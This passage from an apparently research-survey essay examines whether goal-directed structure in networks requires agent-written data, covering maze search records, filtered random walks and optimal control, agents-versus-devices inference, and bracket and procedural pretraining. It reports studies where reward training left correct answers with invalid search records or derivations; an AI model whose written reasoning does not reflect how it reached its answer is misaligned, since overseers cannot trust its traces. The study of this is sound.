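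Gupta and colleagues also replaced the networks' internal representation of the current cube with that of another cube equally far from being solved, choosing pairs with no good next turn in common. Networks trained to predict the colours switched more often to a turn that was good for the substituted cube, so their internal state influenced which turn they chose. Like expert-like play in chess, this result does not show that the networks represent the outcome as a goal.

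Models still needed examples of solutions even when they learned the effects of turns. Gupta and colleagues divided a fixed amount of data between random turns and solutions, then trained for five passes. Results were best when random turns made up about an eighth of the data, because a larger share left too few solutions to learn from.

The effect of reward training also depended on what the network had already learned. In one experiment with the smaller cube and only brief training on solutions, a network without pretraining on random turns solved about 0.01% of cubes both before and after reward training. With the most pretraining, success rose from 12.9% to 37.7%. Reward training has almost nothing to reinforce when a network almost never solves a cube, which is a problem for any account that attributes goal-directed behaviour to reward alone.

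### Search records from the wrong maze

A shortest solution leaves out the search that found it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written record of that search teaches a network to search. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 30-by-30-cell mazes.

The records came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each cell $n$ it calculates

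$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the path from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance remaining. The algorithm repeatedly explores from the cell with the lowest total until it reaches the goal. Its record lists the cells it considered and their costs.

One network learned to write only the solution to a maze, and a second learned to write a record of a search of that maze, then the solution. For a third, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the search records between mazes but kept the correct solutions. On new mazes of the same kind, the first network produced correct paths in 10.0% of cases, the second in 79.9% and the third in 83.3%. On another set of mazes, where the generator placed walls at random, the network trained on matching records succeeded in 56.2% of cases and the one trained on swapped records in 89.1%.

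Training did not teach the third network to make its record depend on the maze, because the two were unrelated in its training data. Its records were never valid searches of the maze it was solving. Text that looks purposeful can therefore improve performance without showing how the model finds its answer. Writing out something that resembles A* also does not make a network an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the network may not carry out any such search internally.

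How the swapped records helped is still uncertain. A network that writes a long record gets many more steps of computation before it commits to a path, and its activations can process the maze during those steps regardless of which tokens it writes. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that such tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, even if their ordinary meaning is misleading. This explanation fits matching records more easily than swapped ones, because an ideal predictor of swapped records would ignore the maze when writing them. The records also gave those networks far more training text per maze than the solution-only network had, so the gap between 10% and 80% may have several causes.

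Valmeekam and colleagues found that, with a smaller corpus of 50,000 mazes, swapping a few of the records reduced accuracy, but swapping all of them brought it back to about the original level or higher. A network trained on a mixture cannot reliably distinguish relevant records from irrelevant ones, which may be worse than learning to ignore all of them.

For the network trained on matching records in mazes with randomly placed walls, reward training raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%. Among correct paths, however, the share with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended on the path, so this training did not directly encourage the network to keep its record accurate.

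Even without swapped records, the connection between derivations and answers can weaken on harder problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. As the problems grew from 15 operations to 23, the share of correct answers that had an invalid derivation rose from 0.5% to 31.6%.

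## Random walks that look goal-directed

The comparisons so far classify each corpus by whether an agent chose the steps. This classification fails for some corpora, because a process with no goal can produce the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a controller that has one.

### Keeping the walks that come home

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small networks trained on walks across a square grid. Every walk starts at the origin and has 20 steps, each to the left, right, up or down. The corpus includes only walks that finish at a set endpoint, all equally likely. One could build it by generating random walks and deleting those that end elsewhere. If the endpoint is the origin, this keeps about one walk in 32.

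The surviving walks drift towards their endpoint. The formula for the drift is simplest in the diagonal coordinates $u=x+y$ and $v=x-y$, because every step changes each of these by exactly one, up or down. If the endpoint has coordinates $p_u$ and $p_v$, and $\tau$ steps remain, a step that changes the coordinates by $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ has probability

$$\Pr(\Delta)=\frac14(1+\mu\,\Delta u)(1+\nu\,\Delta v),\qquad \mu=\frac{p_u-u}{\tau},\quad \nu=\frac{p_v-v}{\tau}.$$

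Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the average changes per step still needed to arrive on time. Suppose the endpoint is the origin and the walker is at (4,0) with 12 steps left. Then $u=v=4$, so $\mu=\nu=-1/3$. A step left lowers both coordinates, which gives it a probability of

$$\frac14\times\frac43\times\frac43=\frac49.$$

A step right has probability 1/9, and steps up and down have probability 2/9 each. With only 4 steps remaining, $\mu=\nu=-1$ and the walker must go left.

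Counting routes gives the same answer. Of the 245,025 twelve-step routes from (4,0) to the origin, 108,900, or 4/9, begin with a step left. This calculation involves no preference. Uniform sampling of finished Othello games gives each move a probability in the same way, as the number of completions that begin with that move divided by the total number of completions.

The training data covered only the first eight steps of each walk, when the drift is milder. For example, a walker at (3,0) after seven steps goes left 38% of the time and right 15%.

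### Two possible endpoints

In another version of the corpus, half the walks end at (4,0) and half at (−4,0), and nothing in the sequence shows which. An ideal predictor has to weigh the two possibilities:

$$\Pr(\Delta)=\sum_{p} w(p)\,\Pr(\Delta\mid p),$$

where $w(p)$ is the probability of endpoint $p$ given the steps so far. Suppose the walker is at (2,0) after six steps. With 14 steps left, there are $3003^2$ routes to the nearer endpoint and $1001^2$ to the farther one, so the nearer is nine times as likely. Averaging the two sets of step probabilities with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 30% for right, 22% for left, and 24% each for up and down.

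Andreas's account of text has the same form, with hidden intentions in place of endpoints. If a program picks the endpoint before the first step, the endpoint fits his rough definition of a desire, because it strongly affects the walker's steps but does not depend on anything the walker observes. Generating random walks and deleting those that end anywhere else produces the same sequences in the same proportions, but the walker then has no endpoint to aim for during the walk. A network can therefore infer a hidden target from a sequence whose source had no target.

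The transformers trained on this version came within six parts in a million of the lowest possible loss, so they must weight the endpoints almost perfectly in their predictions. They can do this without a separate internal estimate of the endpoint, because the weights depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps taken.

### A controller that takes the same steps

Now suppose that a controller sets the step probabilities. It must be at the endpoint when time runs out, and it pays for departing from random behaviour. In 2006, Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, introduced a class of control problems with this kind of cost. If $p(x'\mid x)$ is the random walk's probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$, and $u(x'\mid x)$ is now the controller's, one step costs

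$$\sum_{x'}u(x'\mid x)\log_2\frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)}$$

bits. Choosing uniformly among the four directions is free, while going left with certainty costs 2 bits.

*On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* gives the equations for a fixed deadline. Let $V(t,x)$ be the lowest expected cost from square $x$ at time $t$. It satisfies

$$V(t,x)=\min_u\sum_{x'}u(x'\mid x)\left[\log_2\frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)}+V(t+1,x')\right].$$

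Substituting $z=2^{-V}$ makes the minimum easy to find. The sum is smallest when $u$ is proportional to $p$ times the next $z$, which gives

$$u^*(x'\mid x)=\frac{p(x'\mid x)\,z(t+1,x')}{z(t,x)},\qquad z(t,x)=\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(t+1,x').$$

At the deadline, $z$ is 1 at the endpoint, where the controller incurs no further penalty, and 0 everywhere else, where the penalty is infinite. Working backwards from these values gives $z(t,x)$, the probability that a purely random walk from $x$ at time $t$ finishes at the endpoint. The best controller therefore takes each step with the probability that the step has among random walks that finish there. Mathematicians call this reweighting of a random process Doob's h-transform.

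In the first example, with 12 steps left at (4,0), the lowest expected cost is 6.1 bits. Going straight to the origin would bring the cost to 11.7 bits, with 8 for the four certain steps and 3.7 for being back at the origin after the remaining eight. Random steps add no cost, so the best controller wanders while it has time to spare.

*Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* traces the correspondence to a problem Erwin Schrödinger posed about the most probable path of moving particles, which researchers later found to be equivalent to optimal control. In *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, Chetrite and Touchette (2015) build on work by the mathematician Wendell Fleming to show that, over a long enough run, a random process conditioned on an unusual average behaves like an optimally controlled one.

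In 2004, Kappen developed a related theory for noisy continuous motion in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*. He found a critical noise level at which the best plan changes qualitatively. A similar change occurs in the two-endpoint version if the walks are longer. From (2,0) with 40 steps left, the walker goes left slightly more often than right, 25.9% against 24.6%, so it drifts back towards the midpoint. With 14 steps left, it leans towards the nearer endpoint. An animal that moved this way would appear to delay choosing between the endpoints and then pick one.

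### Where the equivalence stops

A filter and a controller can thus produce the same corpus, although the filter's data is non-agentic and the controller's is agent-generated. The grid-walker study calculated the step probabilities by counting the remaining routes from each square, and a program that uses such a count before every step could reasonably be considered a planner. A network trained on the walks gets no information about which method produced them.

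Interfering with the process would reveal the difference. If someone moved the walker to another square halfway through, the controller would recompute its route and still arrive if it could. The random program would keep moving at random, and the filter would usually delete the walk. The corpus contains no such interference and omits the deleted walks.

The equivalence also depends on an unusual kind of controller. In lecture slides, Todorov (2014) explains that it can impose any dynamics but incurs a penalty for pushing the system away from its passive behaviour. A chess player has an opponent and gains nothing from moving randomly. If we kept only the random chess games that White won, both players' moves would be skewed towards a White win, because the filter favours any move that makes one more likely. Expert players of Black try to prevent a White win, so filtering random games by their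 result would not reproduce expert play.

For routes, however, movement can range from random to purposeful. The objective that Todorov minimizes also includes a penalty $q(x)$ for each state the system occupies. Suppose this penalty is the same everywhere and the trip ends on arrival instead of at a deadline. If the penalty is zero and a random walk is certain to arrive eventually, the best controller walks at random. As the penalty rises, long routes become less likely, and in the limit only the shortest remain.

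### The same loss from different learners

The grid-walker study also compares 36 transformers with 60 recurrent networks, trained on the same three versions of the walk: one returning to the origin, one with two endpoints, and one returning to the origin around obstacles. A recurrent network reads one step at a time and carries information forward only through its internal state, while a transformer can attend to all the earlier steps at once.

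The transformers and recurrent networks both predicted almost perfectly. Every transformer came within 0.014% of the lowest possible loss, and every recurrent network came within 0.26%. A small recurrent network had the largest gap, on the obstacle version.

The transformers' first attention layer averaged a code for each step taken so far. Because opposite directions had opposite codes, the average gave the walker's displacement per step. After right, right, up and right, for example, it corresponds to (0.75, 0.25). A second code recorded how many steps had passed. Later layers used both to compute probabilities for the next step.

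Immediately after attention, three numbers, $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$, accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the transformers' activations. Probes could also read position from the recurrent networks, but these networks did not isolate it as a separate stage. The same three numbers accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variation in their internal states.

The transformers' position stage was also nearly the same in every version, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 between the best-trained networks for different versions. The networks became more specialised only after that stage, when they computed the probabilities for their own version. So where the walks had to end changed the later computation much more than it changed the map.

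In the obstacle version, the transformers retained more information than they needed to predict the next step. Obstacles block the left and right moves at (−2,0), (0,0) and (2,0), so an ideal predictor assigns a probability of one half to each of up and down at all three. The transformers still represented the three positions differently. The researchers attribute this to the architecture, because attention can work out position with little computation whether or not the next prediction requires it.

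The comparison shows that a learner's inductive bias can determine how it organises its world model even when the data and the loss are the same. The researchers tested only tiny networks, and only on the kind of walks used in training. Their evidence comes from probes and attention patterns, not from editing the activations. The comparison also gives no reason to attribute a goal to either kind of learner, since a learner can predict the corpus just by reproducing the drift.

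### Relabelling where a walk ended

Random walks can also train a system that reaches targets on request. In *Learning to Navigate Wikipedia by Taking Random Walks*, Zaheer, Marino and colleagues (2022) split Wikipedia into paragraphs and treated the links between them as a graph. A program started at a random paragraph and followed random links for a fixed number of steps. They then labelled the last paragraph as the target and trained a network to predict each link from the current text and the target. Each example's target was therefore the place where the walk happened to end, as in the Manhattan random walks, where each example began with the destination.

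A network that imitates random walks labeled with their targets can learn to navigate for the same reason that filtering produces drift. Suppose a page has two links, A and B, and a random walk reaches the target 20% of the time after A and 5% of the time after B. The program that generated the data follows both links equally often, but among the walks that end at the target, A appears four times as often as B. A network that copies those walks gives A a probability of 80%. If it always followed the most probable link, it would choose A every time.

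Zaheer and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives on a graph of 200,000 paragraphs that was not used in training. They chose each target by taking a random walk from the start and gave the network up to 100 steps to find it. The table shows how often each method succeeded for walks of different lengths.

| Method (Zaheer and colleagues) | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
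| Copying random walks | 85.3% | 76.4% | 67.5% |
| Copying shortest paths | 86.7% | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4% | 40.2% | 41.6% |
| Choosing links at random | 12.3% | 14.9% | 12.3% |

Copying random walks worked about twice as well as reinforcement learning for nearby targets. Zaheer and colleagues explain that both methods explored about equally, but imitation provided a training signal at every step, while rewards were rare. The result is evidence against the claim that target-reaching behaviour requires reward. It doesn't settle whether such behaviour counts as having a goal, because the experimenter supplies the target, as with the Manhattan networks' compass.

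Shortest paths gave better results than random walks for distant targets, by 17 percentage points at 20 steps. Finding them for all of Wikipedia would have taken far too much computation, so Zaheer and colleagues used random walks there. They trained on the 2017 version, with about 36 million paragraphs, and tested on the 2018 version. Their best networks reached 96.1% of targets at 5 steps and 92.2% at 20.

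The skill depended on the text, since replacing the paragraph representations with random numbers reduced success on the small graph to about 17%. It also depended on how the researchers chose the targets. When they chose a target first and walked backwards to find a starting point, the network trained on forward random walks reached only 31.1% of the targets at 5 steps, while the one trained on shortest paths reached 74.3%. A network can learn to reach a target from random walks that end there, but random walks rarely end at pages with few incoming links.

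The network could choose only among existing links, so it could not make an illegal move. These tests therefore did not measure whether it had learned the rules of the graph.

### Agents and devices

If the sequences alone cannot reveal how they arose, one alternative is to define agency by which description predicts the behaviour best. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* if a rule maps its inputs directly to outputs, and as an *agent* if its outputs approximately maximise some goal. They begin with equal odds and use Bayes' rule:

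$$P(\text{agent}\mid y)=\frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y)+M_d(y)}.$$

Here $y$ is the observed sequence of actions, given the system's inputs. $M_g(y)$ is its average probability under all the agent descriptions considered, and $M_d(y)$ is the same average for devices.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes a mistake.

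A triangle's straight path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. Even a 66-step route to the blue balloon, when 36 steps would have been enough, counts as an agent's, because it is hard to explain with a simple reactive rule how the triangle reached such an awkward spot. Running in circles and following the walls both count as a device's behaviour.

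The calculation classifies a uniformly random walk of 100 steps as a device with probability 0.92 and an agent with probability 0.08. Neither description fits the walk well. A model that chooses each step by rolling a fair four-sided die would assign the sequence a higher probability than either does, but the calculation has no separate category for randomness.

The result can also change with the definition of an agent. In one test, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon and then turns towards the green one. The comparison strongly favours the agent description if agents may change goals, but it favours the device description by a similarly large margin if each agent must keep a single goal.

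This kind of comparison can detect the drift in walks that return to the origin, but not its cause. After watching one 20-step walk return, an observer should favour "a walk steered home" over "an ordinary random walk" by about 32 to 1, and after two such walks by about 1,000 to 1. But steering walks home and filtering ordinary walks for those that return give every corpus the same probability, so no number of walks can favour one explanation over the other.

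The criterion still serves its intended purpose, which is to find the more useful description for a particular observer. Orseau and colleagues are willing to call even a purely reactive system an agent, such as the policy network from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which is complicated to describe mechanically but easy to describe as trying to win. By the same reasoning, filtered random walks could count as an agent's. But researchers testing whether goal-directed structure comes from agents in the data need to know how the data arose, which the criterion does not establish.

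### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every attribution of agency depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. To apply these conditions, an observer has to decide where the boundary lies, which causes to include, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation.

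The filtered walks illustrate the first two choices. If the boundary encloses only the random program, the steps come from a random number generator and have no goal. If it encloses both the program and the filter, the system produces walks that always end at the origin, and changing the filter's setting changes where they end. The second system looks much more like an agent, although it can't correct a walk in progress.

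Goals are the hardest condition to settle, because any behaviour can be described as serving one. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°, which could be said to have the goal of doing so. Similarly, no record of actions can rule out an agent that values every outcome equally, since any action is then as good as any other. Separating meaningful goals from empty ones requires a further principle, such as a preference for explanations that are simple or that predict well.

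Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof. They argue convincingly that an observer must make these choices, but less convincingly that the choices are arbitrary. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, yet some frames suit a given problem much better than others. Here, an observer who treats the walker as steering will correctly predict the walks in the corpus, but if the random program made them, the observer will wrongly predict what happens when someone pushes the walker off course.

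Random chess games, filtered to keep only those White wins, would be a useful third corpus alongside expert games and unfiltered random games. Their moves would tend towards a White victory even though no player was trying to win. If a network trained on them developed a representation of winning that influenced its moves, that representation could not be a copy of a player's aim.

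## Formal languages as training data

Random chess games and random walks still have a world for the network to track, such as a board or a grid. Some researchers have instead trained networks on strings that describe no world, then tested whether this helps the networks learn English, computer code or the control of a simulated body.

The Othello and Manhattan studies tested what each network had learned about the world represented in its own corpus. In the formal-language studies, researchers train each network on one of several corpora, then train all the networks on the same target task and compare their performance on it. If strings generated without a goal prepare a network for the task as well as human writing does, the benefit of the human writing probably did not depend on the writers' purposes.

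### Strings of brackets

A *formal language* is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. In the language of nested brackets, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, and pairs may sit inside one another but may not cross. The string `([{}])` belongs to this language, but `([{])}` does not, because the square pair crosses the curly pair.

A program can generate strings of matched brackets by flipping a coin at each step to decide whether to open a bracket of a random type or close one. The program pursues no goal, and the number of open brackets follows a random walk that never falls below zero.

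Suppose the string so far is `([{}`. The next symbol may open a new bracket of any type, but only the square bracket can close. To predict which bracket can close, a network must track which brackets are open and in what order. A memory that returns the most recent item first is called a *stack*. If pairs may cross, either the square or the round bracket can close next, so the network only needs to count the open brackets of each type.

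Human languages also link distant words. In "the keys that the man lost were old", the verb "were" agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "man".

### From brackets to Spanish

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained recurrent networks on different initial corpora and tested them all on Spanish. Before the test, they froze everything in each network except its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual words), which they trained on Spanish. Any skill at relating one word to another therefore had to come mainly from the initial corpus.

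They measured perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average penalty $-\log p$. A perplexity of 170 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 170 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| First corpus | Source of the sequences | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | program | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | program | 493 |
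| Piano performances | people | 256 |
| Nested pairs | program | 171 |
| Pairs that may cross | program | 170 |
| Java code | people | 139 |
| Eleven other human languages | people | 61–118 |
| Spanish | people | 52 |

The symbols in both paired corpora, nested and crossing, had the same frequencies as Spanish words, so the fairest baseline is the random corpus with those frequencies. Writing each symbol twice, as a pair, reduced perplexity from 493 to about 170. Nested pairs did no better than crossing pairs, which suggests that the benefit came from remembering unmatched symbols and did not require a stack.

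Whether people produced a corpus with a purpose does not explain its place in the table. Pianists and programmers both choose their next step for a reason, but the bracket corpora did better than the music and worse than the code. The music and code corpora were also much smaller than the others (23 million and 9.5 million tokens, against 100 million), and Papadimitriou and Jurafsky compared them only with the random corpora.

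Human languages prepared the networks far better than brackets did. But perplexity still ranged from 61 for Portuguese to 118 for Korean and Turkish, even though all the language corpora came from Wikipedia and were the same size. Turkish contributors presumably write with as much purpose as Portuguese ones, so differences in purpose probably don't explain this range. Perplexity was instead generally lower for languages that shared more grammatical features with Spanish.

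In a later study, *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a billion tokens of one formal language, then continued training the whole network on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. Crossing brackets gave the best results in all three languages, followed by nested brackets. A corpus that repeated each block of ten random symbols came third, and random symbols came last.

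The two bracket corpora had matched distances between paired brackets, so distance does not explain why crossing brackets did better. When 1% of the brackets in a nested corpus were made to cross, perplexity fell by an average of 5 points, and when 10% were made to cross, it fell by 9.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky describe the first stage as a way to give a network an inductive bias. This makes it harder to separate the data from the learner, because the weights from the first stage become part of the learner in the second. A tendency that looks built in could have come from earlier training data.

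### How much English can brackets replace?

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, asked which formal languages help most. They predicted that the best ones would contain nested or crossing pairs, as human language does, and would be easy for a transformer to learn at any length. Crossing brackets meet the first condition, and they meet the second because a transformer can follow them by counting. Nested brackets of several types are harder because the transformer also has to track their order.

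Each network had 160 million parameters and trained first on a formal language or on one of several control corpora, including English text held back from the main corpus. It then trained on the main corpus, about 665 million tokens of English web text. The last column shows how many steps of training on the main corpus each step on the first corpus replaced.

| First corpus (Hu and colleagues) | Final loss on English | Steps replaced |
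|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets, 64 types | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| Held-back English | 3.754 | 6.65 |
| Nested brackets, one type | 3.760 | 3.01 |
| None | 3.780 | – |
| Random strings, each written twice | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | −5.97 |
| Random binary digits | 3.810 | −6.60 |

Crossing brackets reduced the loss by 0.039, which lowers perplexity from about 43.8 to 42.1. They reduced the loss by 0.013 more than the held-back English did, but that difference is less than the reported uncertainty on each loss, about 0.015.

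The 500 extra steps on English replaced about 3,300 steps on more English, nearly as many as the 3,600 replaced by 500 steps on crossing brackets. This is odd, because extra steps on the same kind of data should not replace so many more steps than they add. Hu and colleagues note that they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of both stages, so the extra steps were not the same as training for longer. Much of the saving may therefore come from restarting a partly trained network, whether it trained on brackets or on text. Random strings made the results worse, so the first corpus still has to contain something to learn.

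Hu and colleagues generated strings that had the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as the crossing-bracket corpus but did not follow its rule. These strings helped less than the corpus itself, and those that matched only single-symbol frequencies helped least.

The brackets' clearest advantage over English was in memory. When a passage repeated a list of words, networks trained first on crossing brackets predicted the repetition with a loss of 3.297, compared with 3.354 for networks trained first on held-back English and 3.393 for those with no first stage. The advantage in recognising grammatical sentences was much smaller: the bracket-trained networks scored 71.8%, and both other groups scored 71.0%.

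Hu and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter network on 1.63 billion tokens of English. A version trained first on crossing brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, which is 33% fewer. Both versions trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers use for working models, so the reduction might be smaller in a full training run.

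### Sorting, sets and stacks

Brackets are one kind of *procedural data*, which simple programs generate without reference to the world. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several other kinds in *Procedural Pretraining*. In one, the network had to copy a random sequence without its duplicates, so that 4, 7, 4, 2 became 4, 7, 2. In others, it had to sort a sequence or merge two.

The researchers first used tiny two-layer transformers to find out what each kind of data teaches. One test presented 30 pairs of markers and values, then asked for the value paired with one of the markers. Initial training on brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Other kinds of data helped with other tasks, such as adding numbers written backwards. Shuffling the symbols within each sequence of the most effective initial training data removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on the order of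 the symbols.

For English, code and mathematics, Jiang and colleagues used larger networks and the sorting, merging and duplicate-removing tasks instead of brackets.

| Target corpus | Procedural tokens | Share of the usual data needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Documented code | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 10.4 million | 86% |

The benefit persisted in networks with up to 1.3 billion parameters and with up to 10.5 billion tokens of training data.

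The order of training stages can matter as much as their content. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that small language models scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require combining several facts if they first learned to simulate a stack, a task that made up 1% of the training tokens. They predicted ordinary text about as well with this stage as without it. Simulating a queue, which returns the oldest item first instead of the newest, did not give the same gains. Mixing the stack task into the ordinary text helped much less than putting it first, and adding it after the text gave no benefit.

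### Which parts carry the benefit

In the small networks that Jiang and colleagues trained, the benefit of the first stage depended on how it arranged the weights, not just on their sizes. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the sizes but destroys the arrangement, accuracy fell sharply.

To find out where the useful structure was, they transferred only some of the transformer's trained layers and reset the rest to random values. For uncommented Java code, transferring only the attention layers worked best. For English, the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, were more useful. A network that kept only those layers needed 42% of the usual web text, compared with 55% for one that kept all the trained layers.

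Some of what a network learns in the first stage can hurt its performance later. After training on duplicate removal, a small network found the right value in the marker test only 18.9% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues kept its attention layers and reset its feed-forward layers, accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Hu and colleagues looked for reuse more directly. After training a network on crossing brackets, they identified the half of its attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that mattered most for predicting the brackets. They then trained the whole network on English and switched off the other half. The network predicted English better with the bracket heads than with a random half of the heads, and much better than with only the other half. It was therefore still using heads it had developed for brackets, although it needed the others for its full performance.

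This result and the finding that feed-forward layers help English more can both be correct, because Hu and colleagues compared attention heads only with other attention heads, and the two studies trained their models on different corpora first.

### From Wikipedia to simulated robots

Predicting text does not require acting towards an outcome. The closest test of agentic use comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to act from a fixed record of behaviour and rewards, without trying anything itself. The Decision Transformer treats such a record as a sequence to predict:

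$$(\hat R_1,s_1,a_1,\hat R_2,s_2,a_2,\ldots),\qquad \hat R_n=\sum_{t=n}^{N} r_t.$$

Here $s_n$ is the state of a simulated body at step $n$, $a_n$ is the action taken, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The number $\hat R_n$ is the total reward from step $n$ to the end of the record. It describes what happened later, as the destination label does for a random walk through Manhattan. At test time the experimenter sets it to a high value, and the network predicts actions that tend to go with a high reward.

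In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) trained a small three-layer transformer on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then on records of three simulated bodies: a running "cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, the average rose from 74.7 without Wikipedia to 78.3 with it. Starting from GPT-2, a much larger network trained on web text, gave 80.1. A network first trained to predict the pixels of images scored 3.7. Reid and colleagues predicted that everyone would one day use a pretrained language model for this kind of task.

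But they had not tried pre-training on a meaningless corpus. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generated one from a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Their chain had 100 symbols, with randomly chosen probabilities for what followed each. If the random numbers behind those probabilities ranged from 0 to 1, no next symbol was more than about 2.7 times as likely as any other, so the corpus contained little to learn. They also tried a corpus in which every symbol was an independent, uniformly random choice, which left nothing to learn about order.

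They used the same control code as Reid and colleagues and added a four-legged body, which raised the number of tasks from nine to twelve. The third column averages their published scores over the nine tasks the two studies share.

| First corpus | Reid and colleagues, nine tasks | Wang and colleagues, same nine tasks | Wang and colleagues, all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
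| Wikipedia | 78.3 | 62.0 | 69.9 |
| Independent random symbols | – | 63.9 | 71.3 |
| Random Markov chain | – | 65.4 | 73.6 |

The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because Reid and colleagues used three runs per task and stopped training early, while Wang and colleagues used 20 runs and averaged the scores from the end of training.

In the later study, Wikipedia helped, but both random corpora helped more. On the twelve-task average, the Markov chain led Wikipedia by 3.7 points and independent symbols led it by 1.4. If the runs are independent, the spread between them implies a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two such averages, so the Markov chain's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead for independent symbols is less certain, and more than half of it comes from one set of hopper records.

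The random corpora also took less training. The Markov-chain network was trained for 20,000 updates in its first stage, a quarter of the number used for Wikipedia, and 1,000 were enough to match the Wikipedia average. Making each symbol depend on the previous five symbols instead of just one reduced the score from 73.6 to 71.8, so longer-range structure did not help here.

### Did human writing add anything?

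On these control tasks, there is no evidence that training on Wikipedia gave the network anything useful that training on goal-free sequences could not. Wang and colleagues doubt that the networks carried over any useful features, and suspect that the first stage of training made later training smoother.

They found further support for this when they repeated the test with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action using a simpler network without attention. Its average score rose from 78.0 to 84.9 after a first stage of training on random states and actions with fixed random rules, and to 83.7 when every state and action was independent of the others.

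The benefit therefore seems to differ from the one in language, where independent random integers made the final loss worse. Shuffling the weights within each layer, as Jiang and colleagues did, would also be a good check on the control networks. If these networks kept their advantage after shuffling, that advantage would have come from the size of the weights and not from anything the networks had learned about sequences.

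The comparison is still a narrow test of human writing, because a three-layer transformer can learn little of what Wikipedia contains, and encyclopedia articles contain almost nothing about how to move a hopper's joints. GPT-2 did slightly better than the small Wikipedia network, but neither study trained a network of GPT-2's size on random symbols for comparison. Human writing might help more on a task where its content matters, such as following written instructions.

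### Memory without a target

The bracket experiments are good evidence that networks can learn reusable mechanisms for memory and nesting from data that no agent produced. They do not show that a network acquired a goal. The language tests measured only prediction, recall and grammar. In the control tests, the experimenters supplied the rewards and asked the network for a high total reward, so even the best score does not show that the network had preferences of its own.

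A different second stage could test whether the first corpus affects which goal a network learns. For example, the second-stage training records could all show a walker moving towards a light that is always to the north, which fits both the goal of reaching the light and the goal of going north. Researchers could then move the light and compare networks first trained on stories, brackets or random symbols. If the walker's direction differed consistently between these networks, that would show that the first corpus had influenced which goal they learned, an effect that average scores on control tasks cannot reveal.

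Memory for nested brackets could still be useful to a system that has goals. A planner that interrupts one task to finish another, and then returns to the first, also has to remember unfinished items in order. Training on brackets might therefore teach a network one component of goal-directed structure. Whether a network can learn internal optimisation from goal-free data is a separate question. The program that generates the brackets has no goal, so a network that learned this memory from it would have to get a goal from somewhere else.

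## Generated text by simulated authors

Nothing in the programs that generate bracket strings acts as a writer. Other researchers generate text and control whether it seems to come from consistent authors. Their experiments test the claim that a predictor learns to model the people who wrote its training data.

### An encyclopedia that contradicts itself

Andreas illustrated his account of language models with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both. If "whales are mammals" is in the first set and "whales are fish" is in the second, an O-type author may assert either or both.

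For each document, a program picks one of the three author types at random and draws ten propositions from that type's set. Andreas generated 10,000 documents this way and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. The encyclopedia as a whole contains contradictions, but each document by an A-type or B-type author contains only one set of beliefs.

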